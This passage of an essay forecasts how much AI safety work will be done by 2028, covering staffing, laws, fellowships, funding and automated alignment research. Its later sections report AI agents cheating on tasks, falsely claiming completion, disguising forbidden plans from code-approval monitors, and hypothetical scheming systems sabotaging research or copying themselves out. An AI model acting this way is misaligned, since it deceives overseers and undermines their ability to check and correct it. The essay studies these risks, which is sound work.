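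Other companies may not follow. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* also reports that David Robinson, a leader of OpenAI's safety team, had recently resigned.

### Work that the law requires

Laws can keep safety work going after an incident is no longer in the news. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic, at its revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, more than the estimate above for its yearly spending on safety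 computing.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. Auditors have to examine each company, and the company's staff have to prepare the evidence. If eight companies each needed 10 auditors and 15 employees, the audits would take 200 FTEs. Companies would have to start hiring in 2027 to be ready.

The net gain would be smaller, because some of those people would already be doing the work. Mowshowitz points out that the major companies test their models before release anyway. A legal duty adds the most work at companies that had done little.

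Required work may also be less useful than voluntary work. Anthropic has its own scaling policy but wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company can file one plan for the law and follow another. He also fears that companies could write risk reports that meet the rules without revealing much. A headcount would still include everyone who worked on such reports.

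Voluntary agreements create weaker demand for safety work than legal requirements do. The accord that several companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). AP reports that the accord is 308 words long and that the government has not explained how it will work. Amodei's proposed law would require far more, including risk assessments before training begins and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. It is only one executive's outline, so a forecaster should treat it as a separate possibility.

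### A range for 2028

A forecast can start from Olson's count of 373 safety staff among about 11,000 employees at four companies. If total staff grows by 30% a year, to about 18,600 in March 2028, the forecast depends on the share of employees who work on safety.

| Safety share of staff | What might produce it | Safety staff in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rivals draw level and reassigned staff return to products | about 370 |
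| 3.4% | The share stays where it was in March 2026 | about 630 |
| 7% | All four companies make lasting moves like Anthropic's | about 1,300 |

The 2% is a guess. The 7% is roughly what the share would have been in March 2026 if each company had permanently moved another 100 people to safety. In the lowest case, the number of safety staff barely changes even though the companies grow by more than two thirds. Olson's tally may use a broad definition of safety staff, so a planner interested only in alignment research should start from a smaller number.

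## Forecasting the supply of researchers

A donor can transfer $10 million in an afternoon, but the recipient needs months or years to turn it into research. It has to advertise jobs, choose among the applicants and wait for the people it hires to leave their old jobs. The new researchers then need training and an experienced supervisor. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the number of able people (L in the formula from the first section) and how fast it can grow.

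The non-profit FAR AI is an example of the delay between funding and hiring. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. A commitment made in early 2025 might therefore fund a researcher who starts in late 2026.

Doubling a team's staff does not immediately double its work. Suppose a team of 15 experienced researchers hires 15 newcomers, each of whom does half as much as an experienced researcher in the first year and takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time. The newcomers add the work of 7.5 experienced researchers but take up the time of 3, so the team of 30 does the work of 19.5. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can turn into useful work within a given time. A shortage of supervisors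 can limit this capacity even when there are plenty of applicants.

### From first interest to independent work

A software engineer who became worried about AI in early 2026 and wanted to work on safety could apply for a fellowship, a common route in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The autumn cohort of MATS, the training programme that supplied data for McAleese's headcount, had an application deadline of 7 June and was scheduled to run from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows who show promise as independent researchers can then apply for an extension, which starts in December. Six months after the deadline, the engineer would have had ten weeks of supervised research and might still be looking for a job. A doctorate takes far longer. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) estimates four to eight years.

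Most applicants to MATS do not get a place. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the stage where mentors ranked them, and about 120 received offers to work with about 100 mentors. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source, gives 461 applicants and 60 places for summer 2023. If that is right, applications grew almost fivefold in three years while places only doubled. Part of the growth may come from the switch to one central review, which was first used in 2026.

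Anthropic's fellowship has grown faster, from a pilot for 10 to 15 people to more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The weekly stipend in the table comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and the other figures come from the programmes themselves.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension | Four months |
| Intake | About 120 per cohort, three cohorts a year | More than 200 since early 2025 |
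| Published research | More than 215 publications in four years | Over 65% of fellows |
| Later work | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic's safety staff |
| Stipend | $19,200 | $3,850 a week |
| Computing power | $24,000 | About $15,000 a month |

The 65% publication rate is the closest figure to a completion rate, though some recent fellows may still publish. The 35% hiring rate could mean as many as 70 hires, but McAleese counted only 40 safety researchers in all of Anthropic in 2025. Either Anthropic's safety staff has grown very quickly or his count was too low.

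When it advertised the summer 2026 programme, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were in the field. The newer figure of 75% may reflect departures, slower hiring or a different definition of the field. Some alumni would have found safety jobs without a fellowship. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 21 with a mentor's reference, though MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. A reference that helps a candidate win a job adds to total research only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able.

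These figures allow a rough forecast of the workforce:

**next year's researchers = this year's × (1 − share who leave) + new fellows × share who stay + direct hires**

If every MATS cohort has 120 fellows and Anthropic keeps taking about 120 a year, the two programmes train about 480 people a year. If 75% of them stay, that adds 360 researchers. If we start from McAleese's 1,100 people and guess that 10% leave each year, the workforce would grow 23% to about 1,350, before any direct hires. This is probably somewhat too high, because some people attend both programmes and some were already in the field. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) also lists tracks for January 2027 that go beyond safety, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems.

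### Whether money or talent limits the field

MATS calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". MATS trains people, so it has an interest in saying this, but it needed about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which supports the claim. Mentors are experienced researchers, and donors can't produce more of them in a few months.

The same programme's admissions also support the opposite view. About 480 of the 600 people who reached the mentors' stage in summer 2026 got no offer, so there may be many capable people whom nobody has funded. However, MATS chose the 600 by taking the highest scores, and its mentors may have thought many of them unready. Rejected grant applications are just as ambiguous. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, and a low rate can mean that the fund was short of money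 or that the proposals were weak.

A better test is what a funder would do with twice the money. If it would fund the next-best applicants and expect good work from them, the limit is money. If it would leave the extra money unspent, the limit is talent, or the supervisors and organisations needed to employ more researchers.

A jump in funding can change what limits the field within a year or two, because money can grow much faster than the number of trained people. At $300,000 per FTE, the $80 million that the main safety funds gave in 2023 would have paid for about 270 people, so money could plausibly have been the limit then. The $1.6 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026 would pay for about 5,300. That is almost four times the combined headcount of roughly 1,370, which includes many people who work for companies or governments and need no donations. Some of the $1.6 billion will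 pay for computing power, work in later years or projects outside the narrow definition of safety, but the gap is wide enough that talent and supervision are now more likely than money to limit the field as a whole.

American biomedical research went through a slower surge. In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health over ten years, or about 7% growth a year. The government doubled it in five, at about 15% a year, and then kept it roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the surge and the slowdown created substantial adjustment problems. Researchers write more proposals when grants become larger and more numerous. They also submit more when an agency cuts the number of awards, because each proposal is less likely to succeed,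 and this strains the agency's reviewers. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend smooth growth, with temporary funding to carry research groups through sudden changes.

AI safety can probably absorb growth of more than 15% a year, because it is small and can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning. The slowdown could be harder for it, because if donations jump and then level off, programmes that expanded during the boom will keep producing fellows for jobs that no longer exist.

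### How much of the money goes into higher pay

New money can also run into a shortage of researchers without anyone leaving it unspent. Romer starts from simple arithmetic:

**spending on researchers = number of researchers × average pay**

If the number of researchers cannot change, extra spending can only raise their pay. A single laboratory can still use a grant to hire more researchers, but only by taking them from other laboratories.

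Goolsbee (1998) measured this effect in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* by comparing scientists' and engineers' pay, from a large US household survey, with changes in federal research and development spending between 1968 and 1994. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Consistent with this explanation, electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, while civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, did not, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

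Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research public money produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If a funder expected 150 extra researchers from such an estimate, the true number might be 100 to 115. He also found crowding out. Firms without federal money had to pay more for the same engineers, so they could afford less research. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went to higher salaries, but in his summary Goolsbee wrote only "a significant fraction".

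Later evidence is more encouraging. In *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, Thomson and Jensen (2010) studied a group of rich countries between 1980 and 2005. They counted the researchers whom businesses employed, rather than research spending, so higher pay could not be mistaken for extra research. They found that subsidies and tax breaks increased the number of researchers. The published version, *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013), found that in the short run employment responded to tax breaks slightly more than spending had in earlier studies. If higher pay had absorbed most of the subsidy, employment should have responded much less than spending. Firms may have relabelled some staff as researchers to claim the tax breaks, although Thomson and Jensen think this is less likely with staff than with expenses. They also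 cite a study of 17 countries in which research spending rose by about 20% more than research employment, which might mean higher pay or more equipment.

Goolsbee's result suggests that AI safety researchers will cost more when several large donors start hiring at once. This may already be happening at MATS, where the stipend rose from $15,000 in summer 2026 to $19,200 for winter 2027 and the computing budget per fellow doubled, though a longer programme could explain some of the increase.

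The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, the federal government paid for a large part of all American research, so it could influence pay across a whole profession. Safety donors are small buyers in the market for machine learning engineers, where AI companies have far more influence. Donors' money is more likely to raise the pay of the few people who can already lead a safety project. Second, defence employers often have to hire US citizens, whereas many safety organisations can recruit abroad.

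### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Instead of training newcomers, a donor could pay established scientists to switch to safety. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, using NIH calls for proposals on particular topics. The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's past work by comparing its wording with the scientist's published abstracts, then looked at which competitions the scientists entered. If many ignore a large grant on an unfamiliar topic and compete for a smaller one closer to their past work, the difference in money indicates how much they dislike changing topics.

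In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect to receive roughly $4 million before changing 30% of their research, which is more than the NIH gives under any of its common types of grant. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of his study, which found that even a fairly small change of direction required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers adds that the expense may still be worth it, because more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants.

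Attracting 100 established scientists at $4 million each would cost $400 million, though that money would also pay for research the donor wants. But a call for proposals will probably attract mainly people whose work is already close to the topic. The conference papers fit this prediction, since far more of them are about interpretability and adversarial robustness, which are close to ordinary machine learning, than about scheming and deception by AI systems.

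Myers's estimate probably overstates the cost of moving into AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new materials and years of study, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same models and much of the same code. Most recent safety papers at the large conferences come from researchers with no known link to safety organisations or funders, so a lot of researchers have moved part of their work without a targeted grant. Some may have changed direction less than the paper count suggests, because they simply described their old subject as safety. The NIH data also cover only people with a research record, who have much more to give up than students do.

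### What makes researchers move

Surveys of concern about AI are a poor guide to the supply of researchers, because people can worry for years without changing jobs. Applications to training programs are better evidence, and the number of alumni working in the field several years later is better still.

Research opportunities attract people. Romer reports that American universities increased the number of doctorates they awarded in natural science and engineering from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreigners rose from 4,500 to 9,000. Foreigners accounted for about two thirds of the increase. If AI safety recruits in a similar way, visa rules could matter as much as the number of fellowships. MATS pays for its fellows' visas when they need them.

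Pay seems to matter less to people at the start of a safety career. MATS's summer programme paid about $1,250 a week, roughly a third of what Anthropic's fellows receive, plus housing and meals, and still had 2,200 applicants. But few of them can have had a choice between the two programmes, so this does not show that they would have turned down more money.

Access to advanced models and the people who build them also attracts researchers, as does the prestige of a well-known employer. Anthropic's fellowship offers all of these, and over a third of its past fellows stayed at the company. That is good evidence that Anthropic can recruit, but weaker evidence that independent organisations could do so by offering the same salary. A donor who wants more researchers outside the companies may also have to pay for computing power and negotiate access to models.

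Alarming events may also bring people in, although the timing makes this hard to test. Conference papers on safety more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. Some authors may have become worried, while others may just have found chatbots new and interesting. The break-ins of summer 2026 came too late to affect summer or autumn applications to MATS. The number of applicants for winter 2027 would be a better test, especially if MATS kept the same admissions procedure.

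Some safety researchers change employers out of conviction. Jan Leike, one of the two Superalignment leaders who resigned from OpenAI, moved to Anthropic. Such moves don't change the total number of safety researchers, so forecasters should count them separately from people entering or leaving the field.

### What an extra $100 million would buy

Suppose yearly funding for safety research rises permanently by $100 million. We assume an FTE costs $300,000 a year, including salary, overheads and computing power. For comparison, an Anthropic fellow's stipend and computing power cost about $380,000 annualized, excluding the cost of mentors.

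| Assumption | New researchers in the first year |
|---|---|
| Pay stays flat and there are enough able people | 333 |
| Pay rises 30%, for new researchers only | 256 |
| Pay rises 30%, and 500 existing researchers get the same rise from the new money | 141 |
| Pay stays flat, but the field can train only 100 people a year | 100 |

The estimate of 256 people is based on the whole cost of an FTE rising in step with pay, from $300,000 to $390,000. If salary is only half of the cost and other costs stay the same, the new cost is $345,000 and the money pays for 290 people. Raises for existing researchers make a much bigger difference. If 500 of them each cost $90,000 more, that takes $45 million and leaves only $55 million for recruits. Goolsbee's work is a reason to worry about this case, because employers find it hard to pay newcomers more without also raising the pay of existing staff.

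If the field can train only 100 people a year, $70 million is left over in the first year. The new money would support 100 researchers in the first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and the full 333 in the fourth. In the first three years they would do 600 FTE-years of work, compared with 1,000 if all 333 could start at once.

Some of the leftover money could pay for more mentors. If the extra mentors raised the intake to 150 a year from the second year onward, the first three years would yield 683 FTE-years instead of 600. With a deadline after only two years, the gain would be 50 FTE-years, or less if the mentors had to give up much of their own research to teach.

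## Forecasting safety work done by AI systems

Training a researcher takes years, but a company with spare computing power can start a thousand more AI agents in an afternoon. If agents come to do much of the research, a headcount will no longer measure the total, because a safety team of 40 people could double its output without hiring anyone. In the formula from the first section the agents' work is A, which has three factors of its own:

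**A = C × s × u**

C is the computing power used for AI research, s is the share of it used for safety, and u is the useful work done per unit of computing power, in FTEs. Managers can change s within days if customers, courts or rivals give them a reason to. The hardest factor to estimate is u, because it depends on how good the agents are at research and how much human time they take up.

### Research with a score to improve

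Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a narrow kind of safety research. They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could read the other agents' results and build on them. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

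A method's score was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a test closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

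The agents found a method that improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

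The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, so any working method would have won. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

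Agents were still much cheaper than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used to train the models.

In another test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the score covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

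Other experiments of this kind have also gone well. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In April 2026 Anthropic had agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision, after 800 hours and at a cost of $18,000. Two people recovered 23% in a week. All these experiments are limited in that the agents had a numerical score to improve, and Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this. The blog version of their study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

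### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, plus money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

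They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and the graders found a few minor results interesting. But the agents showed poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

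Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures were probably not peculiar to one model, since Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5, so this evidence will probably go out of date quickly.

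Chen and Kirgis used the same model, so most of the difference between their results must come from the tasks and how they set up the agents. A forecaster therefore needs at least two values of u. Agents may soon do much of the work of making models resist jailbreaks, which has a ready score. But u may still be close to zero for checking whether a model has a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has yet described, since that work has no score.

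### How much research AI systems lead at Anthropic

Experiments do not show how much work research agents do in an ordinary week at a company. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of AI involvement in its own research and development (R&D) in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 3, the AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises.

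Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The index is imprecise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to judge AI work is risky. The index also covers all AI R&D, not just safety research, and it measures who leads the work rather than how much more of it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people take almost as long to check them as they used to take to do them, output hardly rises.

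On 5 November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had access to private company data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. People at both METR and Anthropic who saw that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think that AI systems contribute a lot to research at Anthropic, but they cannot calculate u from what the company has published.

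### How human judgement limits the speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which go on judgement that only people can supply, such as choosing the question and deciding what the results mean. If AI systems do the rest ten times faster, the other 80 days shrink to 8. The project takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the machines took no time at all, the 20 days of judgement would remain, so the project could never run more than 5 times faster. The general rule is known as Amdahl's law:

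**speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)**

Here h is the share of the project that needs people, and k is how many times faster the rest runs.

| Share that needs people | Speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

When human judgement makes up 20% of the work, doubling the machines' speed raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the human share raises it to 5.3. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could do at most 1% of the work in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

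If a researcher spends the 8 days when the machines are running on her next project, she can complete five projects in the time that one used to take, although each still takes 28 days from start to finish. A forecast of how much research gets done should therefore use the factor of 5, and a forecast of when a particular result will arrive should use 3.6. Both factors fall if the agents' work needs more checking than a colleague's would. With 10 extra days of checking, each project takes 38 days, and the factor of 3.6 falls to 2.6.

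### What 1,500 agents are worth

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If 5% of them worked on safety, that would be 1,500 agents. The 5% is an assumption, because the published figures divide computing power rather than agents. In one week in July, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D and about 12% of the part that Raj describes as AI-driven. If 12% of the agents worked on safety, that would be 3,600 agents.

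Forecasters can't assume that 1,500 agents will do the same amount of useful work as 1,500 researchers. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person, but it may spend many of those hours on dead ends or on repeating what another agent has done. In Chen's experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy were versions of one approach that built on earlier published work, so doubling the number of agents would not have doubled the number of ideas.

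The agents also need supervision. The supervisors are already in the headcount, so a forecaster has to subtract the time they lose from their own research. The table gives the human equivalent of 1,500 agents for different guesses about quality and supervision.

| Work of one agent, compared with a full-time researcher | Before supervision | One supervisor per 50 agents | One supervisor per 15 agents |
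|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 720 | 650 |
| 10% | 150 | 120 | 50 |
| 2% | 30 | 0 | −70 |

The negative number means the company would get more research done if it switched the agents off and let the supervisors return to their own projects. The company may also not have enough supervisors. With one for every 50 agents, it would need 30 people, which is three quarters of the 40 safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic in 2025. With one for every 15, it would need 100.

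Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only part of the supervision that agents need. Its software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and only about 50 reach a person, according to Mint. Watching for dangerous behaviour therefore seems to take little human time, but deciding whether 1,500 agents' research is correct and worth pursuing probably takes much more.

The amount of safety work AI systems do also depends on their price. An agent that runs all year at $4 an hour costs about $35,000, compared with the $300,000 per FTE assumed in the previous section. An agent that does 10% of a researcher's work is slightly worse value than a person, even before the cost of supervision and experiments, but one that does 50% is more than four times better value. A modest improvement in the agents could therefore persuade many employers at about the same time to spend on computing power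 instead of salaries, and the amount of AI safety work could jump.

### The case that most of the work will come late

Some people expect AI systems to do most of the safety work ever done, and to do it shortly before the deadline. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from the possibility that it will take a lot of difficult work to make safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If AI systems speed up research on making AI more capable while safety research depends on people, who are few and slow, the safety work will probably not be finished in time, so AI systems would have to speed up safety research too.

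He therefore proposes the intermediate goal of building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder for people than building a safe superintelligence unaided, and the system could then do the remaining research much faster than they could.

If AI systems do much more safety work each year, most of the total could come near the end, and a forecast of it would depend heavily on the assumed deadline. As an invented example, suppose 1,500 people work on safety for three years, while AI systems do the work of 100 people in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. The total is 15,600 FTE-years, of which AI systems do 71%, and about three quarters of the total falls in the last year. If the deadline comes a year earlier, the total is only 4,100 FTE-years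 and the AI share is 27%.

Carlsmith argues that human research done now may affect how well AI systems do alignment work later, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work for them to learn from and few experts to give them feedback. He worries that the idea of leaving the problem to AI will make people complacent.

### Whether anyone can check the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Researchers have to judge how a very capable model will behave in the world from indirect evidence, such as how honest it is in tests, because they cannot test its safety by releasing it and watching for a disaster. People often make such judgements badly. In physics, later experiments usually expose the mistake, but a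 mistake about a dangerous model might be discovered only after its release.

They give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. AI systems will also make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the name.

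Counting agents can also overstate how much safety work is done, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and miss the danger only when it is false, the chance is still 50%. Both cases would be counted as ten studies, although in the second the last nine add almost nothing.

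Carlsmith replies that some safety research is much easier to check than the rest. He distinguishes research that aims to raise a measured score, ordinary science that uses experiments or mathematics, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, because science has a good record of checking such work. AI agents could then run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, which would help people judge the conceptual work. He also expects companies in other industries to work on checking AI output, since they too need to know whether it is good.

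AI systems may be able to do some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result does not show that the researchers drew the right conclusion from it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors in those conclusions. In the Kirgis study, the agents never accepted a draft in their own reviews, and they raised many of the graders' objections. That is encouraging, but both papers were poor, and the agents might reject good ones too.

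Carlsmith's reply seems strong for the kind of research Chen tested and much weaker for the final judgement that a model is safe to release. A forecaster could count scored work at nearly full value and discount the rest heavily until someone shows that people can check it.

### Whether the systems are trustworthy

The problem is worse if the AI systems are scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own. Carlsmith writes that such a system might sabotage the research, hold back good ideas, manipulate people or copy itself to computers outside the company. Reviewers would have to look for deliberate deception as well as mistakes, and scientists in most fields have little practice at detecting deception.

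Milder dishonesty is already common in some settings. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Cheating was much rarer in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, where monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In a few, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the software that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

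Carlsmith has three replies. The first AI systems good enough for the job may not scheme, especially if they resemble current models, which he thinks are very unlikely to be scheming. If they do scheme, researchers may be able to detect and prevent it, partly with help from less capable AI systems. As a last resort, people could use a scheming system for work that they can check very thoroughly, while blocking its chances to do harm. He finds this option frightening and would use it only until better methods were available.

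Each of these replies affects how much research gets done. One person may be able to oversee 50 agents if the company trusts them, but if it suspects them of sabotage, it may need one supervisor for every 15 or fewer. The table above shows how quickly the human equivalent falls when each person oversees fewer agents.

### Competition for the same machines

Agents that can do safety research can also do capabilities research, and companies have strong reasons to use them for it. At Anthropic, even by the more favourable of the two July figures, about 88% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D went to something other than safety. If the number of agents grows tenfold and safety's share stays constant, safety research gains a great deal of labour, but so does capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer.

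Capability research may also be easier to automate than alignment research. One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that companies can judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure. Alignment, the reader said, depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent. The reader feared that no amount of work would remove this difference. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on something for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

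In reply, Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of judging results also slows the automation of capability research, though he accepts that parts of alignment are harder to judge. In *AI for AI safety*, he argues for directing the most advanced AI labour towards safety. A company can do this faster with agents than with people. If it had 30,000 agents, it could move another 15% of them (4,500) to safety the day it decided to, but they would help only if enough people were available to supervise them.

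The July figures are weak evidence against the pessimists. Safety work accounted for a larger share of the AI-driven computing power than of the total, which suggests that safety researchers at Anthropic rely on AI systems at least as much as their colleagues do. The figures cover only one company for one week, and other companies may be quite different.

### Running out of calendar time

Some research takes time no matter how many agents work on it. If an experiment takes half an hour, an agent can run 48 in a row each day, using each result to plan the next. If it takes a month, the agent can run only 12 in a year. Ten times as many agents can test ten times as many ideas at once, but they still have to wait for the results.

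The surge might also begin too late. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might become good enough to solve the problem, but that people might then have too little time to use them or give them too little computing power. He thinks rushing the research while AI systems are rapidly building more capable successors would be extremely dangerous.

Two proposals would ease the shortage of time. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict the outcome of long experiments, so that agents run only the most promising ones. Carlsmith wants AI developers to slow down, and considers this important even if automated research succeeds. Once AI systems do much of the research, a delay would add far more work than the same delay would today. In the third year of the invented example, people and AI systems together do the work of 11,500 researchers, so six more weeks would add about 1,300 FTE-years, compared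 with about 160 from today's field. But if the remaining questions need month-long experiments, six weeks is enough for only one more round.

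## Combining the parts into a forecast

To forecast a range, a forecaster combines a headcount, a growth rate and some idea of what donors, companies and AI systems will do. The first step is to define AI safety work, because a forecaster who picks a starting number before doing so may count the wrong people.

1. Fix the definition of safety work and the deadline.
2. Set the starting value, using a count that fits the definition.
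3. Choose a range for each driver: money, the companies' safety share, the supply of people and the work of AI systems.
4. State how the drivers move together.
5. Add up the work from now to the deadline.
6. Compare the result with the simple trend, and explain any large difference.
7. Write down what would change the forecast, with dates.

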